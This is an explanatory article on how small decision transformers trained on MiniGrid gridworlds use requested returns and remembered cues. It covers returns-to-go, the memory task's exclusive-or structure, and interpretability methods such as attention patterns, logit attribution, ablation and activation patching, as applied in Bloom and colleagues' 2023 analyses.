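# How decision transformers use remembered cues and requested returns in gridworld memory tasks

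## What does the memory task ask of a decision transformer, and how can its workings be traced?

A decision transformer is a neural network that learns to choose actions from recordings of past behaviour. It has the architecture of a language model, but it takes in a record of what an agent observed, what it did and how much reward it still had to collect, and it predicts the next action instead of the next word. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed the design for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot gather new ones. On Atari games and simulated robots, it did about as well as the best specialised methods of the time. Unusually, the user specifies in advance the return, or total reward, that the network should obtain. The network should then behave as in training episodes with similar returns,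 including failed episodes if the requested return is low.

In 2023 Joseph Bloom, with Paul Colognese and later with Jay Bailey, trained very small decision transformers on gridworlds (tasks on a board of squares) and searched them for the parts that turn a requested return and an earlier observation into a move. This kind of reverse engineering is called mechanistic interpretability. Most of the detailed evidence comes from their informal research posts, which cover a handful of models. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom and Colognese (2023) described their first analysis as a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence.

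### Predicting actions from a requested return

A recording of one episode lists an observation, an action and a reward for each timestep. The network does not receive the rewards as they stand. Chen and colleagues first convert them into returns-to-go (RTG for short). The return-to-go at timestep t is the sum of all rewards from t to the end of the episode:

R(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

Converting rewards to returns-to-go lets the user request future reward, which a list of past rewards would not allow. The conversion is easy in training because the recording shows how the episode ended. An episode whose only reward is 0.9 on the last step has a return-to-go of 0.9 at every step, and a failed episode with no reward has a return-to-go of 0 throughout.

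The network then reads the sequence

R1, S1, A1, R2, S2, A2, …

where R stands for return-to-go, S for the observation (the 2023 posts call it the state) and A for the action. Each entry becomes one token, meaning one vector of fixed length. Returns, observations and actions each have their own learned map from raw values to vectors, and every token also gets a learned vector for its timestep, the same one for all three tokens of that step. The context holds the last K timesteps, or 3K tokens, and a causal mask keeps each position from drawing on later ones.

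The network predicts each action at the observation token. At S3, for example, it has access to everything from R1 to S3 but not to A3, and it gives each possible action a score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by p(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(b), where the sum runs over all actions b. For tasks with a fixed set of actions, the training loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded action, averaged over timesteps. This loss trains the network to favour the actions that usually went with a given history and eventual return, whether those actions were good or bad, and does not reward it for winning.

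At run time there is no recording to compute a return from, so the user supplies a return, for example 1 for success or 0 for failure. The network picks an action, the environment sends back a new observation and a reward, and the program subtracts that reward from the return-to-go. This repeats until the episode ends. In the code for the early gridworld models, the user sets the starting return on the command line. An example in the project's documentation, also titled *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, passes −1, 0 and 1.

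A toy example from Chen and colleagues shows that conditioning on return can do more than copy recorded behaviour. They recorded random walks on a graph, with a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, and trained a transformer only on these walks. When they conditioned it on the highest returns available, it produced shortest paths. The same paper also compared the decision transformer with plain imitation of the best data. Networks that imitated only the top 10, 25 or 40 percent of timesteps, ranked by episode return, could match or beat other offline methods when data were plentiful. On most environments, the decision transformer performed about as well as the best of these imitators. A reasonable first guess is therefore that the return token selects among kinds of recorded behaviour, but benchmark scores don't show how a trained network does this.

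### A cue, a corridor and two targets

MiniGrid is a software library of small gridworld tasks. An agent that reacts only to its current view cannot solve its memory task. According to the Farama Foundation's *Memory* page, the agent starts in a small room containing an object, then walks down a narrow hallway to a split with an object at each end. One of these matches the object in the room. Here the objects are a key and a ball. The object in the starting room is the cue (called the "instruction" in the posts), the two at the far end are the targets, and the square where the agent has to turn left or right is the choice point.

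An episode ends when the agent reaches either target or runs out of time. Only reaching the matching target earns a reward, which is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit). Of the seven actions, only turning left, turning right and moving forward are useful. In the version Bloom used, the best route takes six steps: four forward, a turn, and one more forward. Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, give 0.892 as the highest return an optimal policy would receive, which matches the formula for six steps and a limit of fifty.

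The agent sees only a window of 7 by 7 squares, which moves and turns with it. In the window's coordinates (column, then row, counting from 0 at the top left), the agent is always at (3,6), the middle of the bottom row. At the start, the cue is at (2,6), directly to the agent's left, and the targets are four rows ahead, at (1,2) and (5,2). Four steps later, the targets are level with the agent, at (1,6) and (5,6), and the cue is no longer in the window.

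Bloom (2023) explains in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* that the network receives this window as 7 × 7 × 20 yes-or-no values. The 20 channels represent the kinds of object, colours and door states that a square can have. Each combination of square and channel has its own learned vector, and the observation token is the sum of the vectors for those present. For example, "key at (2,6)" and "key at (1,6)" have separate vectors, and the encoding doesn't mark them as the same kind of object. If the network treats keys alike wherever they are, it learned to do so during training.

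Episodes differ only in whether the cue is a key or a ball and in which target lies on which side, so there are four variants. Let c be 1 when the cue is a key and 0 when it is a ball, and let k be 1 when the key lies to the left at the split and 0 when it lies to the right.

| Cue | Left target / right target | c | k | c XOR k | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key / ball | 1 | 1 | 0 | Left |
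| Key | Ball / key | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Ball | Key / ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| Ball | Ball / key | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |

Turning right is correct when exactly one of the cue c and the layout k is 1, which is their exclusive-or (XOR). Bloom and Bailey state this rule for turning left, which is equivalent if the labels 0 and 1 are swapped for either c or k.

No linear function of the cue and the layout computes the correct turn. Suppose a score w·c + v·k + b were positive when right is correct and negative when left is correct. The two left-turn rows require b < 0 and w + v + b < 0, which sum to w + v + 2b < 0. The two right-turn rows require w + b > 0 and v + b > 0, which sum to w + v + 2b > 0, a contradiction. A network that only added up evidence from the cue and the layout would therefore get at least one of the four variants wrong, whatever weights it used.

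If the four variants are equally common, knowing only one of the two facts gives a 50% chance of picking the correct turn, while changing either fact always reverses the correct turn. This structure lets an experimenter alter the network's stored information about the cue and look for the effect in a single left-or-right decision.

The first observation contains the targets as well as the cue, so a network might choose the turn immediately and carry only "left" or "right" down the corridor. Or it might carry the cue and combine it with the fresh view of the targets at the choice point. A network with nonlinear layers could compute the exclusive-or needed to choose the turn at the first observation and pass on the answer. Bloom and Bailey suggest that the additive encoding prevents the network from solving the whole task there, because a linear classifier cannot compute an exclusive-or, but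 this argument applies only to a direct linear readout of the observation token. Experiments are needed to show which strategy a trained model uses.

The correct turn also depends on the requested return. If the request is near 0.9, the turn in the table is correct. If the request is 0, the opposite turn matches it, because walking to the wrong target earns nothing. But a request for 0 doesn't strictly require that turn, since an agent that wanders until time runs out also earns nothing. The only reward comes at the end of the episode, so nothing is subtracted from the requested return along the way, and every R token in the context has the same value.

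MemoryDT, Bloom's three-layer decision transformer for this task, has a context of 26 tokens, made up of nine returns, nine observations and the eight actions between them. When an episode is shorter than that, padding fills the slots on the left. After four steps, the agent has made five observations. The first, which shows the cue, is in slot 5, and the current one, at the choice point, is in slot 9. Later sections call these two observations S5 and S9.

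### How a transformer moves and combines information

Each token position in the network has its own vector, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (its initial vector), and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, with each layer reading from it through a linear map.

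Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. One is the attention head, which copies information from one position to another in two separable steps. The first step determines where the head reads. The head computes a query vector at the receiving position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one, then passes their dot products through a softmax to get weights that sum to 1. (These key vectors are unrelated to the key in the task.) The second step determines what the head copies. It multiplies each position's residual stream by a fixed matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result at the receiving position. Elhage and colleagues call the machinery for the first step the QK circuit and the machinery for the second the OV circuit. Heads in the same layer work independently, and their outputs add.

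The other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. It can combine information that has reached the same position, but it cannot bring in information from other positions.

The architecture already constrains how the network can solve the memory task. The network produces its turn from the residual stream at S9, but the cue is visible only in S5. On the best route, the four intervening actions are all "forward" whichever cue appeared, so their tokens initially carry no information about it. Some attention head must therefore copy information out of S5, either directly to S9 or through a token in between. The requested return can also reach an observation token only through attention. A nonlinear step, in an MLP or in the softmax of an attention head, must then combine the cue with the layout. The architecture does not determine which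 heads and layers do this, or how they represent the cue.

### Attention patterns and direct logit attribution

The attention pattern, the table of weights that a head puts on earlier positions, is the easiest thing to inspect. If a head at S9 puts most of its weight on S5, it is an obvious candidate for the one that fetches the cue.

Attention patterns are a good source of hypotheses but poor evidence of cause. The weights show where a head reads from but not what it copies, and the copied vector may hardly affect the action. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head has to attend somewhere even when no position holds useful information. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the debate over this evidence. It reports that Jain and Wallace found drastically different attention patterns that gave identical predictions, and that Serrano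 and Smith found that removing heavily weighted tokens often changed little, while removing lightly weighted ones sometimes severely damaged the output. Those results come from language processing, but the same reasoning applies to gridworlds.

Once we know where a head reads, direct logit attribution measures what it contributes to the action. The derivation starts with the softmax, where adding the same constant m to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp m. This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. The absolute size of a single logit therefore has no meaning, but differences between logits do, because z(left) − z(right) is the logarithm of p(left)/p(right).

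Suppose for the moment that the network gets its logits by taking the dot product of the final residual stream x with one fixed vector u for each action. Then

z(left) − z(right) = (u(left) − u(right)) · x = d · x

where d is the left-minus-right direction. Bloom and Colognese call such a vector a preference direction. Now x is itself a sum, the token's embedding e plus the output o(i) of every head and MLP that added to this position, and a dot product distributes over a sum:

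z(left) − z(right) = d · e + d · o(1) + d · o(2) + …

Each term is the amount that one component adds directly to the preference for left over right, and the terms, plus a constant from any fixed biases, sum exactly to the logit difference. This difference doesn't measure the other actions. Even when the logit for left is far above the logit for right, the logit for moving forward may be higher still.

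Many transformers complicate this with LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before the final readout. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The subtraction and the learned scale are linear, so one can fold them into d, and the shift adds a constant. The division is not linear, because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector. For a single run, one can measure the standard deviation and treat it as a fixed number. The sum then still holds, with every term divided by that number. But one can no longer use a term to predict the effect of removing its component, since the removal would change the divisor for all the others. Bloom and Colognese removed LayerNorm from their one-layer model for this reason, but MemoryDT has it.

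A larger problem, unrelated to LayerNorm, is that direct attribution counts only what a component adds to the final sum. Suppose a head copies the cue to S9 in a form that favours neither left nor right, and an MLP in the next layer combines it with the layout to produce the decision. Direct attribution would then credit the MLP with the whole decision and the head with none of it. This is a particular concern in a task built on an exclusive-or, because even a correct copy of the cue favours neither turn until it is combined with the layout.

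### Ablation

Ablation is a simpler test, in which the experimenter replaces a component's output while the network runs and observes what goes wrong in its behaviour. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. A head might add roughly the same vector on every input, and later layers may depend on that vector. Zero ablation removes this constant along with anything informative, whereas mean ablation keeps the constant. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for analysing reward models, also identifies zero ablation as the variant most likely to produce activations unlike any in normal operation.

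Unlike attribution, ablation captures indirect effects, because everything downstream runs on the altered input. But it doesn't identify what information was lost. If ablating a head makes the agent turn the wrong way, the head may have carried the cue, the layout, the requested return or something more general that the turn needs.

A null result from ablation is also hard to interpret. Two heads may do the same job, so that removing either one barely affects performance but removing both harms it greatly. Other heads compensate only when another component is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backup heads in language models and cite one measurement in which they made up for about 70 percent of the original component's contribution, so ablating that component would have made it look less than a third as important as it was.

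### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two runs that differ in one chosen fact. For the memory task, the natural pair is two episodes with the same layout, steps and requested return, but with a key as the cue in one (the clean run) and a ball in the other (the corrupt run). The experimenter records the network's internal activations during the clean run, then repeats the corrupt run and replaces the activation at one chosen place with the recorded one. If the network now turns as it did in the clean run, that place carried information about the cue.

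To put a number on it, the 2023 posts use the restored logit difference:

restored = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

where each word stands for the left-minus-right logit difference in that run. A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it brought back the whole of the clean preference. Values below 0 or above 1 can occur, and when the clean and corrupt runs hardly differ the small denominator makes the fraction unreliable. Working with a difference of logits also filters out components that raise left and right together, which is why *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) prefers it to the logit or probability of one answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it too, partly because it can reveal components that push against the right answer.

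This invented example leaves out LayerNorm to keep the sums simple. The key is on the left, so the correct turn is left after a key cue and right after a ball cue. Two heads, A and B, add to the residual stream at S9, and an MLP after them takes the result as input. The entries are direct contributions to the left-minus-right difference.

| | Clean run (key) | Corrupt run (ball) | Corrupt, head A patched | Corrupt, head B patched |
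|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of S9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head A | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Head B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MLP | 3.0 | −2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Logit difference | 5.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Restored | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A logit difference of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1 for left over right, and −3 means about 20 to 1 for right over left. The embedding row doesn't change, because the view at the choice point is the same in both episodes. Patching head A raises the logit difference from −3 to 3, which restores (3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 6/8 = 0.75 of the difference between the runs. Head A contributes 2.5 of those 6 units directly and the other 3.5 through the MLP, which reads its output. Head B has a direct attribution of zero in both runs, but patching it restores a quarter of the difference, all through the MLP.

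The two fractions add up to 1 here because the invented MLP responds to each head separately. In real networks they may not. If the MLP responded only when both heads signalled a key, patching either head alone into the corrupt run would not produce any response from the MLP. The reverse experiment, which copies corrupt activations into the clean run, would identify both heads, because corrupting either one would stop the MLP from responding. If either head were enough by itself, restoring one in the corrupt run would bring the response back, and corrupting one in the clean run would have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call the clean-into-corrupt direction denoising, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They call the corrupt-into-clean direction noising, which tests whether an activation is necessary for it. They stress that neither result implies the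 other.

A high score can show where information is without showing how it got there. For example, copying the entire residual stream at S9 just before the readout gives a restored difference of 1 in any network, because all upstream computation is already complete. To separate a direct effect from one that passes through another component, researchers use path patching, which lets the copied activation reach only one chosen component.

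Patching also finds only what differs between the two runs. Comparing episodes with different cues but the same layout reveals the parts that carry the cue, but misses a head that carries information about the layout, even if the decision depends heavily on it. Finding that head requires another pair of episodes with the targets swapped. A result from one layout may not hold in the other, and there are only four variants, so experiments should cover all four.

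Patching cannot rule out that the intervention itself produces the effect. Both runs in a pair may be ordinary episodes, but the patched run combines activations from a key episode at one place in the network with activations from a ball episode everywhere else, and that combination never occurred in training. Heimersheim and Nanda judge that patches from a matched run tend to disturb a network less than ablations do, but some disturbance may remain. Requested returns make the problem harder because a real episode of this task repeats the same return at every timestep. To stay close to the training data, an experimenter has to change all of the R tokens together, as Bloom did, and he warned that even then such interventions take the model off its usual distribution.

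## How does the return-to-go change the action in a one-layer model?

Before they turned to the memory task, Bloom and Colognese studied a one-layer decision transformer with no memory. Its context is a single timestep, so it chooses each action from only the requested return and the current observation. It cannot show how a cue is carried down a corridor, but it isolates the effect of the requested return. In MemoryDT, the cue and the requested return both reach the choice point through attention, and their effects mix over three layers. The one-layer model has no cue, and the path from the return token to the action is short enough to trace weight by weight. Bloom ran the experiments after Colognese suggested the project, and published the analysis in February 2023. It remains the most complete published account of how a gridworld decision transformer uses its requested return.

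### The task and the model

The task is Dynamic Obstacles, another MiniGrid environment. The agent must cross a fixed-size grid to a green goal square, which is always in the corner, while blue balls move at random. Reaching the goal earns a positive reward that shrinks with the time taken. Walking into a ball or a wall earns −1 and ends the episode. An episode that reaches 300 steps stops with a reward of 0. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it sees the same 7 by 7 window as in the memory task. Here too, the return-to-go stays the same throughout an episode.

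To get recordings, Bloom trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error method, and stored the episodes it produced during training. He would have preferred to sample from several agents of different quality, but storing the training episodes was much quicker. This choice affected the range of returns in the data, which includes −1, 0 and many successes around 0.8, but few low positive returns and none between −1 and 0.

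Bloom then trained decision transformers with zero, one or two layers, widths of 32, 64 or 128, two or four heads, and contexts of one, three or nine timesteps. The model that most reliably performed well had one layer, a width of 128, two heads and a context of one timestep. A longer context probably did not help because, as the project's documentation, *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, explains, the PPO agent itself responded only to the latest timestep. Earlier steps would then hold little that helps to predict the agent's actions. An example command in the documentation trains a model of the same shape on an 8 by 8 grid, with 256 hidden units in the MLP, but it belongs to a refactored version of the code and may not match the analysed model exactly.

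Besides LayerNorm, Bloom removed the tanh functions that the original decision transformer applied to its embeddings. He mostly tracked the difference between the forward and right logits. This measure leaves out the third action, left, but he considered it useful because the left and right logits rose and fell together.

### Three behaviours from one number

To check that the model imitated agents of varying quality rather than always playing well, Bloom ran 500 episodes at each of a range of requested returns and plotted the average return obtained. The plot was an S-shaped curve rather than the straight line a perfectly calibrated model would produce. At a request of −1 the agent failed fairly reliably, at 0 it usually survived until the time limit, and near 1 it usually reached the goal. At other requests, the average return was often far from the requested one. According to Bloom's replies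 under *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a request for 0.3 tended to produce a return closer to 0.8.

Bloom gave two reasons for not worrying about this. Requests between −1 and 0 never occurred in training, so the model had no examples to match. A low positive return requires the agent to succeed slowly, after a particular number of steps, which is hard when obstacles block the way at random. One commenter objected to the second reason because random delays can average out, so an agent might aim for 14 steps and land somewhere between 10 and 18. Bloom accepted that this could be right with unlimited data, but he suspected that the real causes were that low positive returns were scarce in the recordings and that training penalized finishing at the wrong time less than confusing success with failure.

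The analysis used three requested returns: −1, 0 and 0.90. The highest was 0.90 instead of 1 because the time penalty makes a return of exactly 1 impossible.

| Requested return | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.90 | Yes | Yes | No |

The obstacle and goal columns match the requested returns. An agent asked for −1 must collide with something and not reach the goal, and an agent asked for 0 must neither collide nor reach the goal. The wall column shows that the agent avoided walls, which is less expected because walking into one would be the easiest way to earn −1.

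The table and the S-shaped curve suggest that changing the requested return mostly switches the model between a few kinds of recorded behaviour, rather than adjusting its behaviour gradually. This may be largely because the returns in the data fell into three clusters. A commenter described a simpler case in which a similar model was trained on a mixture of a competent agent's moves and random moves in a small maze-like game. At a requested return of 1, the model produced the competent agent's moves, and at 0 it chose evenly among all actions. His account fits this pattern, but it is anecdotal because he gave no figures.

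### How the two heads bring in the return

As in MemoryDT, the one-layer model chooses its action at the observation token, and the requested return can reach that token only through attention. In the one-layer model, only two heads can move it there.

With a context of one timestep, each head has just two positions to attend to from the observation token: the return and the observation itself. If a head puts a share *a* of its attention on the return, it must put 1 − *a* on the observation. Its direct contribution to the forward-minus-right difference is then

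*a* × (effect of the copied return) + (1 − *a*) × (effect of the copied observation)

where each effect is what the head would contribute if it copied only that token. A different request can change this sum in two ways. It changes the vector that the head copies from the return token, and it can change *a*, because the head computes its attention partly from that token. The MLP comes after the heads and can strengthen or transform whatever they deliver.

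To form the return token, the model multiplies the requested return by one learned vector and adds a learned vector for the timestep. Bloom found that the learned return vector has a dot product of about 1.13 with the forward-minus-right direction and about −0.16 with the right-minus-left direction. If a head copied the token unchanged, a request of 0.90 would add about 1.02 to the preference for forward over right, a request of 0 would add nothing, and a request of −1 would subtract 1.13. The choice between left and right would hardly change. These are only estimates, because a head multiplies whatever it copies by its own OV matrix, which can alter the direction. The timestep vectors also varied in how much they contributed to forward, and Bloom could not interpret their slight upward trend over the episode.

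Given this layout, any behaviour that changes with the requested return must depend on at least one head, while a behaviour that is the same at every return can come straight from the observation's embedding. Wall avoidance is the only behaviour in the table that never changes, and it turned out to come mainly from the embedding.

### What each component does when removed

Bloom placed the agent in particular situations and replaced the output of head 0, head 1 or the MLP with its average. Replacing the output with zeros gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the effects came from the choice of replacement value. He reported one example for each component.

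| Component removed | Situation | Requested return | Probability of forward before | Probability of forward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Goal ahead, approached from above | −1 | About 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | Obstacle ahead | 0.90 | About 0 | 0.90 |
| MLP | Goal ahead, approached from the left | −1 | About 0 | 0.88 |

With head 0 removed, the agent facing the goal from above moved forward with probability 0.48, turned right with probability 0.24 and turned left with probability 0.28. Part of the change came directly from losing head 0, which had added to the preference for turning right over moving forward. The rest came through the MLP, which now also contributed less to that preference. Removing head 1 when an obstacle was ahead had a larger effect, again partly direct and partly through the MLP.

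The observation embedding usually favours moving forward unless there is a wall ahead, and each head suppresses this for certain combinations of return and object. Bloom also reported that head 0 does not push the agent into the goal at positive returns, and that head 1 does not push it into obstacles at −1. Bloom describes the combinations as trigrams, a language-modelling term for patterns of three items, which here are a requested return, a feature of the observation such as "obstacle ahead", and an action.

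These roles are not as clear-cut as their labels. Bloom says in his summary that head 1 prevents collisions at a return of 0 and above, but elsewhere he says that the model avoids obstacles only when the requested return exceeds about 0.2 to 0.3. In the MLP example, the object ahead is also described as an obstacle in the caption but as the goal in the heading and text.

The model also seems to have learned to approach the goal from above and from the left separately, with a different component handling each case. The two approaches look different because the agent's window turns with it and the goal is in a corner. The agent has a wall on its left when moving down into the corner and on its right when moving right into it. The training recordings may have encouraged the model to treat the two cases separately. Bloom noticed that the model tended to circle the grid clockwise, with both heads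 and the MLP contributing, and he thought the PPO agent had first succeeded by that route and then repeated it. A clockwise path along the walls reaches this corner from above, so the two approaches were probably not equally common in training.

The safest reading of the MLP result is that the MLP is necessary for avoiding the goal from the left, but the source of its information about the return is unknown. The model avoids the goal when the requested return is −1 but not when it is 0.90. If this also holds for the approach from the left, at least one head must supply information about the return, even if that head's own direct contribution is small. The agent still avoided the goal from this side when head 0 was removed, so either head 1 supplies the information or both heads do. Bloom did not test these possibilities, for example by removing both heads together or patching a different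 return into each.

### What the observation contributes without the return

The wall avoidance in the observation embedding depends on an unusual feature of the input, which is that Bloom passed MiniGrid's integer codes to the model as plain quantities. Each square has three codes, for the type of object, its colour and its state (such as whether a door is open). The object code is 1 for an empty square, 2 for a wall, 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal. The colour code is 0 for an empty square, 1 for the green goal, 2 for a blue obstacle and 5 for a grey wall. No object in this task has a changing state, so the state channel was always zero and training shrank its weights to almost nothing.

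A linear embedding multiplies each number by a weight. For the square directly ahead of the agent, the object weight contributes 0.27 to forward minus right for each unit, and the colour weight contributes −0.742. The square's total contribution is therefore

0.27 × object number − 0.742 × colour number

which gives these values:

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Calculation | Contribution to forward minus right |
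|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 − 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.54 − 3.71 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 1.62 − 1.48 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 2.16 − 0.74 | 1.42 |

A wall ahead strongly discourages moving forward, the goal encourages it, and an obstacle makes almost no difference. This fits the ablation of head 1, after which nothing in the embedding of the square ahead stopped the agent from walking into an obstacle.

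The calculation covers only one of 49 squares. Many other squares had sizeable weights for or against moving forward, and Bloom concluded that the model used much of the view. In this grid the walls are always next to each other and the goal is always green and in a corner, so a model can recognise a situation from many redundant signs. In one of his examples, with a wall to the agent's left, the observation favoured forward over right before any attention head had added information about the return.

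Bloom attributed the imbalance between walls and obstacles to the integer encoding. Object numbers are only labels, but a linear map treats them as amounts. In the object channel, an obstacle's number is three quarters of a goal's and three times a wall's. Colour happens to separate walls from everything else because grey, the wall colour, has the highest number in this task, so a negative colour weight is a simple way to detect walls.

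The encoding surely shaped the weights, but it did not force the model to ignore obstacles. With an object weight of 1 and a colour weight of −4, the contributions would be 1 for an empty square, −18 for a wall, −2 for an obstacle and 4 for the goal, so these two weights would discourage moves into obstacles as well as walls. Another possible explanation for the division of labour is that the right response to an obstacle depends on the requested return, which the embedding cannot access. Walls are the only object the model treated alike at all three requested returns, so wall avoidance is the part the embedding could handle completely. Training a model with the yes-or-no inputs that MemoryDT later used could separate the two explanations. In the comments, Bloom said that he had repeated the work with a better encoding and that the results were "mostly similar if a little easier to interpret".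 This slightly favours the second explanation, but he did not say which results had stayed the same.

### How head 1 prevents collisions

The fullest explanation in the study concerns head 1 at a positive requested return. It has three steps, with the MLP strengthening the result.

When the square ahead is empty, head 1 attends partly to the return token. At a requested return of 0.90, this token favours forward over right, so copying it helps the agent advance.

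When something is in the way, the head attends less to the return, so the return pushes the agent forward less. The head's QK circuit sets how well the observation's query matches the return's key. For the square ahead, this match has a weight of −0.244 on the object number and −0.217 on the colour number. Higher numbers therefore reduce attention to the return and, since the two shares must sum to 1, increase attention to the observation.

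The head then copies more of the observation. Its OV circuit has a weight of −0.864 on the object number of the square ahead and 0.168 on its colour number, this time measured on the forward logit alone. An obstacle has a high object number, so copying it lowers the forward logit. The MLP adds to the effect, and Bloom thought this was necessary to overcome the observation embedding's strong bias toward forward.

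Putting the numbers for each kind of square into these weights tests how selective the circuit is.

| Square ahead | Effect on match with the return (QK) | Effect on forward logit if fully copied (OV) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

The two columns support Bloom's explanation for obstacles. The match with the return is much lower for an obstacle than for an empty square, and copying the observation strongly discourages moving forward. For a wall, the attention also shifts, but the OV effect is almost the same as for an empty square because the positive colour weight cancels the effect of the extra object number. So this part of head 1 detects obstacles but does almost nothing about walls, which the embedding already handles.

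Under this explanation, head 1 should suppress moving onto the goal even more than moving into an obstacle, yet at a return-to-go of 0.90 the agent goes to the goal. The embedding gives the goal an advantage of 1.28 over an obstacle, while the fully copied observation gives it a disadvantage of 1.89. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is for forward minus right and the other for forward alone, and the real head copies only part of the observation. Even so, the square ahead does not clearly explain why the agent treats the goal and an obstacle differently. Other squares, including the walls around the corner, probably account for the rest of the difference.

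These numbers fit an earlier failure, in which Bloom's first models avoided the goal as well as obstacles, as one would expect if their behavior depended mainly on a large negative weight on the object number. The effect of the encoding is easier to believe here than for walls, because any rule that lowers the forward logit in proportion to the object number will lower it more for the goal than for an obstacle. Bloom fixed the problem by showing the model the last step of each episode, where the agent reaches the goal or hits something, more often during training. Ordinary sampling would rarely include that step because an episode can have up to 300 steps.

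Bloom's explanation covers positive returns, but the same arithmetic may also explain why head 1 stops preventing collisions at −1. The return token is the requested number times a fixed vector, and no LayerNorm rescales it, so the part of the attention score that combines the return with the square ahead is proportional to the return and changes sign with it. At −1, an obstacle ahead would increase head 1's attention to the return and reduce its attention to the observation, so the head would copy less of the signal against moving forward. At exactly 0, this part of the score disappears. The model still avoids obstacles there, so the ordinary level of attention to the observation would have to be enough. This is an inference from the published weights, assuming they describe a return of 1, and Bloom did not measure it. Recording head 1's attention in the same position at requests of −1,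 0 and 0.90 would test it.

### Why the roles came out so cleanly

The commenter who had questioned the calibration argument was surprised by how neatly the ablations separated the behaviours. He already believed that reinforcement learning produces behaviours that switch on in particular contexts, but had not expected to find them in single components. Bloom replied that he hadn't either, and that it was easy to think of reasons afterwards. Bloom suggested measuring the separation with something like excluded loss, which measures how much worse a model predicts once a proposed mechanism is removed. He saw no strong reason to expect such neat separation in larger models, and said he would take it more seriously if it appeared in a bigger model with a harder task and a longer context.

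The roles of the model's parts are this clearly separated partly because Bloom adjusted the training settings to make the model as easy to interpret as possible. He kept training long after the loss had stopped improving meaningfully, so that weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, would favour general rules over memorised cases. He had some evidence that the model played well long before it became interpretable. Many decision transformers that were not tuned for interpretability may therefore perform just as well, but with much less clearly separated roles for their parts.

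Bloom's search for evidence also favoured clear examples. He built an interactive app, played the game himself and watched how each component's contribution changed from move to move. This is a good way to come up with explanations, but he acknowledged that it could miss counterexamples. The ablation probabilities come from individual positions, and he did not count how often each component behaved the same way across a large sample of episodes. There is strong evidence that removing head 1 can make this model walk into an obstacle, since the probability of moving forward rose from about 0 to 0.90 in the example. The evidence is weaker that head 1 is responsible for collision avoidance as a whole. It is weaker still for the weight-level explanation, which relies on one square of the view and on a circuit that Bloom read from the weights but did not test by editing them.

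## How does MemoryDT behave, and what does it use its earlier actions for?

The one-layer model's input covered a single timestep, so it included no earlier actions. MemoryDT's input includes up to eight earlier actions, but on the best route those before the choice point are all "forward" and don't indicate which way to turn. Bloom still found that MemoryDT's action tokens attend to one another, and he suspected that they help the model infer what kind of agent it is imitating. This idea makes sense only because the recordings came from one agent run in two ways.

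### The recordings and the model

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, Bloom describes how he made the training data. He took an agent design from BabyAI, a research platform for gridworld tasks with written instructions, and trained it with PPO until it reliably solved the memory task. This agent is recurrent, which means that it carries a hidden state from step to step and can remember the cue. (Bloom calls it a GRU in one place and an LSTM in another. These are two similar kinds of recurrent network.)

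He then recorded 24,000 episodes, one third of them at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. Temperature is a number T that divides the agent's logits before the softmax:

p(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T)

At temperature 1, the agent acts as it did in training. At temperature 5, the differences between logits shrink to a fifth of their size, so the agent acts much more randomly. For example, if the best action's logit were 5 higher than that of each of the other six, the agent would take that action with probability 0.96 at temperature 1 and 0.31 at temperature 5. Bloom wanted the noisier episodes because they took the agent off its usual route and sometimes showed it recovering.

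The data also contained useless actions. Besides turning and moving forward, a MiniGrid agent can pick up, drop, toggle and signal "done". Bloom thought the PPO agent had learned to take these extra actions now and then because training gave a small bonus for varied behaviour, which outweighed the small loss of reward from a wasted step.

Each of MemoryDT's three layers has eight attention heads of 32 dimensions. The residual stream has 256 dimensions, and the MLPs use GeLU, a smooth nonlinear function. In short episodes, the padding consists of all-zero observations, copies of the requested return and a special padding action.

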